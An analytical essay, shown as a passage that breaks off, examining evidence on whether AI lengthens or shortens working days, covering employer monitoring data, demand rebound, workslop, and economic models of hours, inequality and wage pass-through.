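In November 2026, news sites reported that people who use AI work up to 90 minutes longer every day. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) credits an earlier article, *AI Users Are Working Up to 90 Minutes Longer Every Day* (Gil, 2026). Both trace back to a late-October press release from ActivTrak, *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026). ActivTrak sells software that employers use to monitor what staff do on their computers.

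The company analysed records of 9,140 office workers at 467 firms between April and September 2026, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). The average workday span was 7.6 hours for people who didn't use AI. For different groups of AI users, it was 8.4 to 9.1 hours, or 48 to 90 minutes longer. Heavy users, who spent more than 45 minutes a day in AI tools over at least five sessions, also worked 18 minutes more after hours than non-users.

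A span runs from the first work activity of the day to the last, so it can be longer than the time worked. Someone who works from nine to four and answers one email at six has a span of nine hours. Wilkins describes the spans as active workdays, which overstates the finding. Wilkins also gives the whole range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours as the figure for heavy users, although it covers lighter users too.

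The comparison can't show that AI made anyone's day longer. As Gil points out, people who already worked long hours may be more likely to adopt AI. The definition of a heavy user makes this problem worse, because someone at a computer for nine hours has more chances to reach 45 minutes and five sessions than someone there for six, even if both use AI equally often per hour. For the same reason, a part-time worker could easily be counted as a light user or non-user.

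A better test is to compare the same people before and after they started using AI. ActivTrak did this for 10,584 people at 376 companies, following their work for 180 days before and 180 days after. Altemus (2026), who manages the company's research, reports in *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells Us About AI Adoption* that email activity rose by 104% and chat by 145%. No kind of activity took less time, according to Fortune (2026), and stretches of uninterrupted work became 9% shorter. But Altemus doesn't report whether these people's days became longer.

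The increases are also suspiciously large. Altemus writes that 57% of the AI users ActivTrak monitors spend less than 1% of their working hours in AI tools, or under 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. Such light use seems unlikely to double the time anyone spends on email. A new role or a big project could lead someone both to try AI and to write many more messages, and without a group of similar people who didn't adopt AI, there is no way to separate the effect of AI from the effect of such changes.

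ActivTrak's other results don't agree with each other very well. In the company's 2025 report, AI users' workdays were only eight minutes longer than non-users', according to HRTechCube's *ActivTrak*. In mid-2026, Altemus's *Moving Beyond the Hype* reported shorter workdays for the people who used AI most.

| ActivTrak report | People in the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI users and non-users | Users' days 8 minutes longer |
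| Early 2026 | The same 10,584 people before and after adopting AI | Email up 104%, chat up 145% |
| Mid-2026 | The most intensive users and moderate users | Spans of 6 hours 46 minutes and 7 hours 5 minutes |
| October 2026 | AI users and non-users | Spans of 8.4–9.1 hours and 7.6 hours |

The moderate users in the mid-2026 report had shorter workday spans than the non-users in the October report, so the two reports must have covered different kinds of workers or measured the day differently. The most likely explanation for much of the 90-minute gap is that busy people with long days use more AI. Some of them may also work longer because they use AI, but these comparisons can't show how many.

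### A passing phase or a choice by management

People may work harder with a new tool only until they have learned it and employers have adjusted. Of ActivTrak's figures, those in the mid-2026 report support this best. Altemus argues that people who build AI deeply into their work get more done in less time, with days 19 minutes shorter than those of moderate users.

However, these intensive users made up only 2% of the people whose records ActivTrak studied (2,369 of 120,620). Altemus doesn't give a workday span for non-users, and the report doesn't show that anyone's day became shorter as they gained experience. People who reach this stage may simply have jobs with shorter days.

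Another figure in the same report suggests that the intensification is not just a passing phase. AI users had about 17 more minutes of productive time a day than non-users, and the gap stayed almost the same over three quarters. If people worked harder only while learning new tools, the gap should have begun to shrink. Altemus takes the steady gap as proof of a lasting efficiency gain, but ActivTrak's productive time measures activity, so the extra minutes could also mean that AI users worked a little harder and carried on doing so.

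There is more reason to think that managers can prevent intensification. Ye recommends that firms agree on an "AI practice", a set of habits for working with the tools. A team might deal with non-urgent AI output in batches, protect some hours from interruption, or pause before a big decision to hear a counterargument. These suggestions are sensible, but Ranganathan and Ye watched people work without such rules, so their study doesn't show that the rules would help. The rules also wouldn't let anyone leave early. An employer who wanted that would also have to keep the target at 80 claims and arrange for somebody else to answer the phone on Friday afternoon.

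Jiang and colleagues found that hours rose less where employers had to compete for staff. The technology was much the same everywhere, so the difference probably came from workers' bargaining power.

Some people already keep the time they save. Zoom, which sells video-calling software, surveyed more than 1,000 office workers with the polling firm Morning Consult, and 76% of those who used AI said it saved them at least half an hour a day. Royle (2026) writes that most of these workers step away from their desks instead of taking on more tasks, and that some run errands or exercise in the middle of the day. Exercising is a better use of the time than pretending to work, but it depends on having a job where nobody minds the absence.

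A manager who finishes early can usually decide to leave, while a clerk has to ask. In *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, Cawley (2026) reports that most ordinary workers don't share their bosses' view that AI has shortened the day. The same bosses say that AI has become an issue in staff appraisals.

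## How cheaper mental work creates more of it

A manager can raise the insurance clerk's target from 80 claims a week to 91 only if there are 11 more claims to settle. In some kinds of work, AI can create that extra demand by lowering the price. If an accountant can prepare a tax return in half the time and charges half as much, some people who used to fill in their own will start paying an accountant to do it. Economists use the term rebound for this rise in demand when work becomes cheaper or faster. The idea goes back to 1865, when the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

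### Elasticity and hours

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. A 1% price cut raises purchases by about 0.5% if the elasticity is 0.5, and by about 1.5% if it is 1.5.

Suppose an industry needs 1,000 hours of work a week, and AI raises its productivity by half. Each unit of output now takes two-thirds as much labour. If prices fall to match, to two-thirds of their old level, customers buy 1.5^e times as much, where e is the elasticity. Since workers produce 1.5 times as much per hour, the hours needed change by a factor of

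1.5^e / 1.5 = 1.5^(e − 1).

| Elasticity | Change in output | Hours needed | Work that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +22% | 816 | Company accounts, insurance claims |
| 1 | +50% | 1,000 | Translation |
| 1.5 | +84% | 1,225 | Software, data analysis |

The examples are guesses based on why people buy the work, not measured elasticities. A company has to file one set of annual accounts however little they cost, and the number of insurance claims for burst pipes depends largely on how many pipes burst. A firm that already translates its contracts might also translate its manuals if the price fell. Demand for software is probably even more elastic, because many small businesses could use a custom program but have never been able to afford one.

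The formula holds only if prices fall by the same percentage as labour costs. If wages make up only half the price, the same productivity gain lowers the price by a sixth instead of a third. At an elasticity of 1.5, purchases then rise by 31% and the hours needed fall to 876. If firms keep the whole gain as profit, prices stay the same and the hours fall to 667, whatever the elasticity.

A single firm usually faces more elastic demand than its industry does, because it can cut its price and take customers from rivals. Managers may therefore see plenty of extra work to win even when there is little for the industry as a whole.

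Any number of people can share these total hours. At 816 hours, the same staff could cut a 40-hour week to under 33 hours. An industry that needs 1,225 hours could hire more people without lengthening anyone's week, but its existing staff would gain no time off.

### Higher standards at home and at work

People can also start to expect more from each piece of work. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan described how this happened with housework. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey retells part of the story in *This Is Why You’re Drowning in Busywork* (2026). In many nineteenth-century cities, even families who did their own cooking paid a laundress. The washing machine, together with running water and electricity, gradually ended that trade, but housewives then did the laundry themselves, and more often. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt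 had to go in the wash. Parents began changing their children's clothes daily instead of weekly.

Studies of how people spent their time partly support Cowan. The sociologist Joann Vanek found in 1974 that American housewives without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s, despite new appliances. But this group shrank as more women took jobs. In 2009, the economist Valerie Ramey estimated that working-age women as a whole did about six fewer hours a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. Men's weekly hours rose by about 13 over the same century, and the average for the whole population rose slightly.

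Appliances therefore saved many women time, but much less than the speed of a washing machine would suggest, and the largest fall in housework hours came while women were moving into paid work. Families also benefited from the extra hours spent on laundry, because they had cleaner clothes.

Employers pay for the hours spent on office work, unlike housework, so they have a reason to stop work that customers don't value. That reason is weaker for internal reports and slides, which nobody buys. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) quotes a worker who edits AI-written reports before sending them to colleagues and sometimes considers adding a grammatical mistake. The worker worries that if every report looks perfect, "people start expecting certain standards from you". This is only one person's account, but it describes two kinds of new work: meeting the higher standard and hiding that a model helped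 to meet it.

Frey is more concerned that AI moves work from paid professionals to their customers. About one in four Americans used AI to help file their taxes. They may notice the fee they saved but not the evening they spent doing an accountant's job, which employment statistics don't record. Some of this unpaid work is worth doing. One family used Claude to find duplicate charges and coding errors in a hospital bill, and cut it from $195,000 to under $33,000. Still, someone who spends their new Fridays off on work that a professional used to do has gained less free time than their contract suggests.

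### Rivals who cancel each other out

Some extra work, such as writing job applications, helps the person who does it only by putting them ahead of someone else. On Freelancer.com, freelancers bid for short jobs, and the jobs studied in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) received an average of 51 bids each. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a cover letter for a particular job with one click.

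Cui and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare freelancers who had the tool with those who didn't. Access made cover letters match the job advertisements more closely and may have raised the chance of a reply by about 5%, though the result for replies is fragile. Across the site, however, the link between a well-matched letter and a reply weakened by 52%. Employers paid more attention to freelancers' past records, which favours established workers over newcomers. The total number of people hired showed no sign of changing.

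The freelancers lost little time because they sent most of the AI-written letters with hardly any editing. But those who spent longer editing were more likely to get the job, so competition could push freelancers to spend more time on each letter again. Employers also have more to read when applying becomes easier. The networking site LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in applications in 2025, which many people attributed largely to AI. At three minutes per application, a recruiter needs 50 hours to read 1,000 applications and 72.5 hours to read 1,450, even if the number of vacancies hasn't changed.

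One way to tell whether extra output is valuable is to ask what would happen if everyone produced less of it. If every applicant sent half as many letters, employers would probably fill about as many jobs. If programmers wrote half as many useful programs, customers would go without things they wanted. Both kinds of output count as rebound and can keep people working, but workers could give up output like the extra letters and take the time off with almost no loss to anyone else. However, an applicant who stops alone may lose the job to someone who carries on, much as a household that stops trying to match its neighbours' spending falls behind them.

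Lawsuits are harder to classify. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts up to fiscal year 2025. After ChatGPT's release, people without lawyers brought an average of 6,423 cases a quarter, up 54.7% from 4,152. The total number of cases rose by only 2.9%, because cases brought by lawyers fell slightly. The share brought without lawyers had barely changed in the years before ChatGPT, then grew by about three percentage points a year.

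The timing of the rise fits AI as a cause, but Cohen-Sasson doesn't claim that it was. Cases without lawyers became more common in civil rights law, for example, but less common in immigration. An analysis of the wording of complaints in two large categories suggests that AI visibly shaped about 14% of those that people wrote without a court form. Even if the share was similar in other categories and nobody would have filed these complaints without AI, they would explain less than half of the increase. The analysis misses people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote in their own words, so AI's actual contribution could be larger.

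The complaints that looked AI-written cited more law but did no better in court. Judges dismissed 61.1% of those that had ended, compared with 53.6% of the others. Some of this extra work has clearly wasted the time of courts and defendants. But a person with a good case who could never have afforded a lawyer benefits from filing it, and if more people file and the success rate stays the same, more cases succeed.

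### Seven hours saved and a longer queue

Speeding up one stage of work can also create a backlog at the next. *AI in Science*, by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, reports on a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. It found that they save an average of nearly seven hours a week with AI and put most of that time back into research. Forty-one percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said the main bottleneck in their research had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

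Suppose the scientists in a laboratory think of ten ideas a month and can test ten. If AI helps them think of 20 and they can still test only ten, the backlog grows by ten a month and they make no more discoveries, unless they get better at choosing which ideas to test. They could instead stop at ten ideas and work fewer hours. Most scientists in the survey evidently preferred to do more research, which is understandable, since many enjoy the work and their careers depend on results.

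Checking the AI's output also takes up some of the time saved. Among the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it on checking, which is more than an hour and 45 minutes for someone who saved seven hours.

The survey has limits. Hall points out that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and Google sells AI. The scientists also estimated their own time savings. A longer backlog doesn't mean longer hours, because a scientist can leave an idea untested indefinitely. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the researchers hadn't measured the quality of the untested hypotheses, although many seemed worth considering. The queue could therefore be valuable work waiting for more laboratories, or poor ideas that scientists spent their saved hours producing and someone else must sort through.

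Academic reviewers may face a similar pile of work. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) argues that AI-written summaries of research are overloading the people who review papers. The title compares the problem to a DDoS attack, which floods a website with traffic until it fails.

### Workslop

In offices, the person at the next stage is often a colleague, who receives polished but empty work known as workslop. In a survey that Stanford and BetterUp researchers ran in August and September 2025, 40% of workers said they had received some in a recent month. The researchers gave 1,150 American desk workers a definition of workslop but not the word, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). Recipients said they spent an average of an hour and 56 minutes dealing with each case.

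The researchers used these answers and the respondents' salaries to estimate that workslop costs $186 a month per employee and about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. The figures are consistent only if the $186 applies just to the 4,000 employees who would receive workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 would come to over $22 million a year. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* presents the figures beside an advertisement for BetterUp's services.

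A more serious problem is that bad memos existed long before AI. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp researcher, told Jacobs, in *Stop the workslop*, that each case takes only about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. On that basis, AI accounts for about a sixth of the time, or roughly $1.6 million of the $9 million. The true figure would be higher if AI also led people to send bad work more often, which seems likely when a ten-page report takes a minute to produce.

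*Workslop* reports a separate survey of 962 full-time American desk workers, which was designed to be representative. In it, 38% had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it. That is 47 minutes a week per recipient, or 18 minutes averaged over all the desk workers. American workers as a whole reported saving about 52 minutes a week with AI in mid-2026, and desk workers probably save more than average. If these estimates are roughly right, workslop cancels a noticeable part of the saving, but far from all of it. If only a sixth of the 18 minutes is due to AI, the loss is about three minutes.

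The answers also depend heavily on the wording. More than half of the workers in this survey admitted to sending at least some workslop, but Axios reports that 18% of AI users in the first survey admitted to sending AI content that was unhelpful, low-effort or poor.

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues asked Microsoft employees what counts as good or bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. Nearly 19% of those who answered complained that senders had left them to check, shorten or redo the work. One described a colleague who had AI summarise a document and then asked the person who wrote it whether the summary was correct. The question invited complaints, so the 19% doesn't show how often this happens. But 64% said that senders should read and check AI-assisted work before passing it on, which would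 return the checking to the person who saved time by using AI. Checking AI output was already one of the new tasks in the Danish workplaces that Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed.

### When people have had enough

Demand for a lot of drudgery is limited, however cheap the work becomes. Customers don't want a second letter about the same missing receipt. The insurance clerk fills in forms because somebody's kitchen flooded, so completing each form faster mostly means spending less time on forms. If demand doesn't respond to price, a 50% productivity gain cuts 1,000 hours of work to 667. Routine paperwork is therefore one of the more likely places for AI to free up time, though a regulator or head office that doesn't have to fill in the forms may respond by making them longer.

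Demand that is elastic now can't stay elastic for ever. Suppose productivity rises tenfold and prices fall to a tenth of their current level. At an elasticity of 1.5, the industry would need 3,162 hours of work instead of 1,000, but customers would have to buy almost 32 times as much. They might want three or five times as many programs, but at some point they would run out of uses for them or time to try them. Elasticity would then fall, and so would the hours of work needed.

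Agents could also do the extra work. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes agents that generate and rank hypotheses, and a Sakana AI system that goes from an initial idea to a draft paper and a simulated review entirely in software. If one agent writes job applications and another screens them, applicants and employers could escalate for years using computing power and hardly any human time. That would still waste money and electricity, but it wouldn't lengthen anyone's working day.

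Agents can't yet take over every later stage. A hypothesis about a living animal still has to be tested in a laboratory, and each call to a model costs money, so scientists have to choose which ideas to spend it on. People may also submit different work when AI judges it. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) describes an online experiment in which some workers were told that AI would evaluate them and others that humans would. Those with an AI evaluator produced more, but their work was worse than that of people who produced the same amount for a human. An employer who uses AI to screen applications could therefore receive more of them.

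The time people spend checking would also grow with demand. If customers order 84% more programs and a person still has to approve each one, approvals take 84% more time, even if agents write all the code.

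## Whether people take higher productivity as free time

Even if customers don't ask the insurance clerk for more work and her employer lets her choose her hours, she may prefer higher pay to a shorter week. Economists have long studied this choice, mostly by looking at how hours change when wages rise.

### When an hourly wage doubles

Suppose a clerk earns $25 an hour, or $1,000 for a 40-hour week. Language models then double her productivity, and her employer doubles her wage to $50 an hour. An hour off now costs her $50 in lost pay instead of $25, which gives her a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But the raise also gives her a reason to work less, which they call the income effect. She could earn her old $1,000 in 20 hours, and whatever she buys with the next $1,000 will matter less to her than rent and food.

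An inheritance would produce only the income effect, because it would make her richer without changing the $25 she loses by taking an hour off. Overtime pay of $50 for each hour after the fortieth would produce mainly the substitution effect, because it would make her richer only if she worked longer. A bonus for every extra claim works much like overtime. A rise in her basic wage has both effects, so economists can't predict from theory alone whether she will work more or less.

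The result depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to her. Suppose that when her spending doubles, another dollar is worth half as much to her as before. An hour's work at $50 then brings her as much satisfaction as an hour at $25 used to, so she keeps working 40 hours and earns $2,000. She will cut her hours if another dollar loses more than half its value, and work longer if it loses less.

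### A fifth of a percent for each percent

Many models of economic growth assume that the two effects exactly cancel, as they do for the clerk who stays at 40 hours. The main evidence comes from the United States, where hours per working-age adult showed no clear trend between 1950 and 2013, although wages rose a great deal. The assumption is also convenient because it lets output, consumption and capital all grow at a steady rate while hours stay the same.

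Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argue that post-war America is the exception to a long-run fall in working hours. In 25 countries between 1870 and 1998, hours per person fell by a little less than 0.5% a year. Even in the United States, hours per worker kept falling after the war, and hours per adult held steady only because a larger share of adults had jobs.

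Boppart and Krusell therefore propose that the income effect is slightly stronger than the substitution effect. In their model, hours follow the rule

new hours = old hours × G^(−ν),

where G is the number of times productivity has multiplied and ν (the Greek letter nu) measures how far the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. If ν is zero, hours never change. To estimate it, Boppart and Krusell take rough long-run averages of 2% a year for productivity growth and 0.4% a year for the fall in hours. Solving 0.996 = 1.02^(−ν) gives a ν of about 0.2, so hours fall by about a fifth of a percent for each 1% rise in productivity. That is close to the 0.15% that Andreescu and colleagues found for the world since 1800.

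If the clerk follows this rule, doubling her productivity and wage shortens her week from 40 hours to 34.8. She earns $1,741 a week instead of the $2,000 she would earn for 40 hours, so she takes most of the gain as money.

The table shows the productivity needed for a shorter week if people take the whole gain as free time, and if they follow Boppart and Krusell's rule.

| A 40-hour week becomes | Productivity multiple, all gains taken as time | Productivity multiple, ν = 0.2 | Years at 2% growth, ν = 0.2 |
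|---|---|---|---|
| 35 hours | 1.14 | 1.95 | 34 |
| 32 hours | 1.25 | 3.05 | 56 |
| 30 hours | 1.33 | 4.2 | 73 |
| 15 hours | 2.67 | 135 | 248 |

By Boppart and Krusell's rule, a four-day week would need productivity to triple, and Keynes's 15-hour week would need it to rise 135-fold. They say that Keynes was right about the direction but "wildly off quantitatively". For living standards to rise eightfold while hours fall, productivity has to rise about 13-fold. Under the rule, that would shorten the American week from 47 hours in 1930 to about 28. The full-time week was 38.5 hours in 2012, so the rule predicts too large a fall for the United States.

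The rule is a useful summary of history, but ν doesn't directly measure what people want. Boppart and Krusell calculate it from two averages and attribute the whole fall in hours to workers' preferences. If unions and parliaments had forced hours down at the same rate against most workers' wishes, the calculation would still give 0.2.

### Hours in rich and poor countries

Comparisons between countries seem at first to confirm the income effect. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) used household surveys from the 48 countries with the most comparable figures. It found that adults in the poorest third of these countries work 28.5 hours a week on average, compared with 18.9 in the richest third. These averages include people without jobs and count unpaid work on a family farm, but not housework or child care.

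About three-quarters of the gap exists because fewer adults in rich countries have jobs, and the other quarter because those with jobs work shorter hours. Among workers in all 48 countries taken together, someone who earns twice as much per hour as another works about 6% less. In *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, the same three economists used a model to compare the income effect with the effect of taxes, and concluded that the income effect was the main reason for shorter hours in rich countries.

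Gethin and Saez, who call the usual view "entirely wrong", find that working hours fall with development mainly among teenagers and people over 60. Once they account for school attendance and public pensions, national income no longer predicts how much these groups work. Among people aged 20 to 59, men's shorter hours and women's extra paid work cancel out in many countries, as they have in the United States since 1900.

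Income may still affect how much people work indirectly, because a country has to be fairly rich to keep its teenagers in school and pay pensions. But neither gives a 40-year-old clerk any time off. Gethin and Saez's evidence is the better guide to her working week, and it gives little reason to expect that growth alone will shorten it.

In the richest countries, the people who could most easily afford time off often work the most. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos find that better-paid workers have shorter hours in most countries, but in the richest ones hours stay flat or rise with the wage. Bell and Slaughter note that the lowest-earning men in Britain used to work the longest hours, whereas long hours are now concentrated among high earners. This may be partly because ambitious people work long hours and get promoted, which would produce the same pattern even if a pay rise made each of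 them want more free time.

High earners also tend to have more pleasant jobs. *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work* (Epstein and Kimball, 2021) offers a theory of how pleasantness affects working hours. Its measure of a job's pleasantness covers how hard people have to work, what the workplace is like and how managers treat them. As jobs improve, people give up less enjoyment for each hour they work, so they may keep working the same hours even if the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect.

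If the theory is right, automating mental drudgery could weaken the demand for a shorter week. A clerk who spends 16 hours a week on forms has a strong reason to want Friday off. If an AI model does the forms and she spends the time helping customers she likes, she may be content with 40 hours, and she would still be better off. Epstein and Kimball calculate that any improvement in jobs large enough to affect hours significantly is likely to be worth a lot to workers, so unchanged hours don't prove that workers gained nothing. AI could also make her want a shorter week more, if it leaves her with only the calls from angry customers.

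### Why Americans work more than Europeans

In the early 1970s, Americans and western Europeans worked about the same number of hours per person. By the early 2000s, the average American of working age worked 25.1 hours a week, compared with 18.7 in Germany and 18.0 in France (Alesina, Glaeser and Sacerdote, *Work and Leisure in the United States and Europe*, 2006). Germans worked fewer weeks a year, which accounted for 44% of their gap with Americans, and their normal working weeks were shorter, which accounted for 26%. The rest came from fewer Germans having jobs.

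The economist Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that taxes explain virtually all the difference. A high tax on wages means an hour of work buys less, so the substitution effect leads people to work less. Alesina and colleagues object that, for this to be true, people would have to respond to pay far more strongly than studies of individual workers usually find, especially studies of men. In their data on a group of countries over time, the apparent effect of taxes disappeared once they accounted for unions or labour regulation. Gethin and Saez's *Global Working Hours* (2025) has a similar result for people aged 20 to 59. Countries with high taxes also tend to regulate working time more and have more people in formal employment, and these differences account for the link between taxes and hours.

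Unions and law explain more of the gap. Alesina and colleagues calculate that legally required holidays account for 80% of the difference in weeks worked between employed Americans and Europeans, and for 30% of the difference in total hours. When unemployment rose in Europe, German and French unions demanded shorter hours to spread work over more people, a policy called work-sharing, under slogans such as "work less—work all". They also asked for higher hourly pay so that members' incomes wouldn't fall, which may have made it harder for employers to keep everyone on.

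Europeans may also value free time more. But the French and Germans worked about as many hours as Americans until the late 1960s, so an old cultural difference can't be the whole explanation. Alesina and colleagues suggest that tastes could have changed after hours began to fall. A free Friday is worth more to the clerk if her husband and friends are free too, so she might turn down a day off by herself but still welcome one that everybody got.

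The gap has since narrowed. *Why Do Americans No Longer Work So Much More Than Non-Americans?* (Birinci, Karabarbounis and See, 2026) compares the United States with 20 other rich countries. People in those countries worked 85% as many hours as Americans in the 1990s and 92% as many in the 2010s. In the paper's model, American hours fell after 2000 mainly because benefits for people without jobs became more generous, above all the public health insurance programme Medicaid.

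The other countries caught up because more of their people found work, even though their hours per worker fell slightly relative to American hours. Shorter working years didn't stop employment from rising, but we can't tell from this comparison whether they helped or hindered it. Taxes and benefits seem to mainly affect whether people take a job, while law and bargaining have more influence on how many hours a year they work.

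### Keeping up with richer people

A worker may also turn down free time because other people are getting richer. The economist Fred Hirsch wrote in 1976 about positional goods, which are valuable partly because not everyone can have them. Suppose a town has 100 houses near its best school and every family works longer to afford one. The price rises, the same number of families live there, and any family that cuts its hours alone risks being outbid.

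*Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours* (Bowles and Park, 2005) describes a study in which Juliet Schor asked Americans how their finances compared with those of the people around them, mainly coworkers and friends. Those who said they were worse off saved significantly less than those who said they were better off, even after Schor allowed for differences in income. Most respondents denied feeling any pressure to keep up, so people may underestimate how much comparison affects them.

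Bowles and Park put the idea into a model in which people judge their own spending against that of a richer group. In its simplest version,

hours = basic hours + v × (richer group's spending ÷ own hourly wage),

where basic hours are what the person would work without comparing and v measures how much the comparison matters. The income and substitution effects cancel in this version, so a higher wage changes hours only through the comparison.

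Suppose the clerk would otherwise work 32 hours, the richer group spends $2,000 a week and v is 0.1. She then works an extra eight hours to keep up.

| What changes | Clerk's hourly wage | Richer group's weekly spending | Clerk's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25 | $2,000 | 40 |
| Only her wage doubles | $50 | $2,000 | 36 |
| Both double | $50 | $4,000 | 40 |
| Only the richer group's spending doubles | $25 | $4,000 | 48 |

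If AI makes everyone richer at the same rate, her working week stays the same, but if most of the gains go to people who are already rich, she works longer even though she is no more productive.

Bowles and Park tested the prediction on ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998. They measured inequality as the ratio of earnings at the 90th percentile to median earnings. A typical increase in this ratio (one standard deviation) went with 3.4% more working hours a year. Taken literally, their estimate attributes 59% of the difference between American and Swedish hours in 1992 to inequality. A chart in CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, an economics textbook, shows a similar pattern for ten countries over the twentieth century, with longer hours where the richest 1% had a larger share of income.

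The link between inequality and working hours is fairly well established, but the reason for it isn't. Bowles and Park adjusted for lasting differences between countries and for changes in union membership, but couldn't find a cause of inequality that was clearly unrelated to working hours. Large pay gaps also make promotion more valuable, so the clerk might work late to get a salary like her manager's even if she doesn't care about her neighbour's car.

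Envy and ambition both discourage a person from cutting her hours when others don't cut theirs. So the clerk's choice of 40 hours today is weak evidence that she would vote against a 35-hour week for everyone. In a model by Oh, Park and Bowles, comparing themselves with others makes people want to work longer hours, but an employer may profit most from hours that are longer still. Workers may then try to shorten the week through collective bargaining or law.

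### Free time needs income

The income effect reduces working hours only if workers get richer. Boppart and Krusell's rule assumes that hourly wages keep pace with productivity, which is roughly true when labour's share of national income is stable.

The next table shows what happens when wages rise less than productivity. It doubles the clerk's productivity in every row and applies the rule with ν = 0.2 to her wage, while only the pass-through changes from row to row.

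| Wage pass-through | Hourly wage | Hours she chooses | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50.00 | 34.8 | $1,741 |
| 50% | $37.50 | 36.9 | $1,383 |
| 25% | $31.25 | 38.3 | $1,195 |
| 0% | $25.00 | 40.0 | $1,000 |

If she gets a quarter of the gain, she gives up less than two hours of work. She might not give up any if her employer pays it as a bonus for extra claims, which strengthens the substitution effect. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that hours rose most where workers had little bargaining power.

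The rest of the gain may go to customers as lower prices, which make the clerk slightly richer when she is the customer. Otherwise it goes to the firm's owners as extra profit. That profit has a pure income effect, like an inheritance, because the owners can take more time off without losing any of it.

If AI becomes much more capable, wages could stop keeping up with output. In 2025 the economist Pascual Restrepo modelled an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. In his model, as computing power grows, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a person, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages could still be higher than they are today.

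Suppose output rises tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%. Total wages would be unchanged, while owners' income would rise more than 23-fold. The country as a whole could easily afford a 15-hour week, but someone who lives on wages would be no more able to afford one than she is now, unless she owned shares or the government taxed the owners and paid everyone a dividend. A dividend would also be more likely than a wage rise to shorten her hours, because it would make her richer without increasing the pay she gives up for each hour off.

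This is a long way from the present, when AI saves the average American worker less than an hour a week. But it shows that Keynes's forecast depended on who owns the machines as well as how much they produce.

### Whether shorter hours make people happier

People who take long holidays tend to say they are happier, but this may be because relaxed people are happier anyway and also take more time off. Alesina and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing how much holiday national laws require, since a worker's temperament doesn't affect the law. They found that people in places with more required holiday "do seem to be a bit happier", but warned that this was far from enough to justify a policy. A government that lengthens holidays may also do other things that make its citizens happier.

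Japan and South Korea provide a more direct test, because both countries reduced the number of weekly hours after which employers had to pay overtime. Japan lowered its standard week in stages from 48 hours to 40, beginning in the late 1980s, and South Korea went from 44 to 40, beginning in 2004. These laws applied even to employers who didn't want shorter hours, whereas trials of the four-day week include only firms that volunteer.

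Daniel Hamermesh, Daiji Kawaguchi and Jungmin Lee reported in 2017 that life satisfaction in both countries may have risen among the workers most likely to have been affected. Robert Rudolf, who studied the South Korean reform in 2014, found that people became more satisfied with their hours but not clearly more satisfied with their jobs or their lives. He suggested that a faster pace at work might have cancelled out the benefit. If so, the clerk would gain little from a 35-hour week in which her manager still expected 40 hours' work and she had no language model to help.

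Together, these studies suggest that shorter hours make people slightly happier at best. A large effect would have been surprising, because the laws changed the week by only a few hours and life satisfaction also depends on health, family and money. A small average gain can still include large gains for people who badly needed the time, such as parents of young children.

### Work as a source of purpose

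Some people object that workers need other things more than free time. A job gives them a routine, colleagues and the feeling of being useful, and people who lose their jobs often become unhappier than the lost wages alone would explain. Keynes kept 15 hours of work a week in his forecast for this reason.

This is a strong argument against a world without work but a much weaker one against a four-day week. In a 2019 study of British people who moved in and out of paid work, the sociologist Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues found that having a job was associated with better mental health, but that about eight hours a week was enough to get most of the benefit. People who choose such short hours may differ from those who work full time, so the exact figure is uncertain. Even so, 40 hours is far above the point at which people start to lose the benefits of having a job.

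It also matters which hours are cut. Copying policy numbers into a form probably gives an insurance clerk less sense of purpose than helping someone whose kitchen has flooded. A scientist who loves research would lose more from a compulsory cut, and might keep working unpaid. A right to shorter hours would suit the scientist better than a limit on hours.

On a 35-hour week, all eight insurance clerks would still see their colleagues and customers. A dismissed clerk would lose that contact, their routine and their income at once.

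## Why employers may cut jobs instead of hours

The clerks' employer mostly decides whether they get a 35-hour week or one of them loses her job, and the two options don't cost the same.

### Ten people and 320 hours

Ten people in an office each earn $2,000 for a 40-hour week, or $50 an hour. A language model then raises their productivity by 25%, and customers want no more work than before. The office now needs 320 hours of work a week instead of 400, so it could employ eight people for 40 hours each or all ten for 32.

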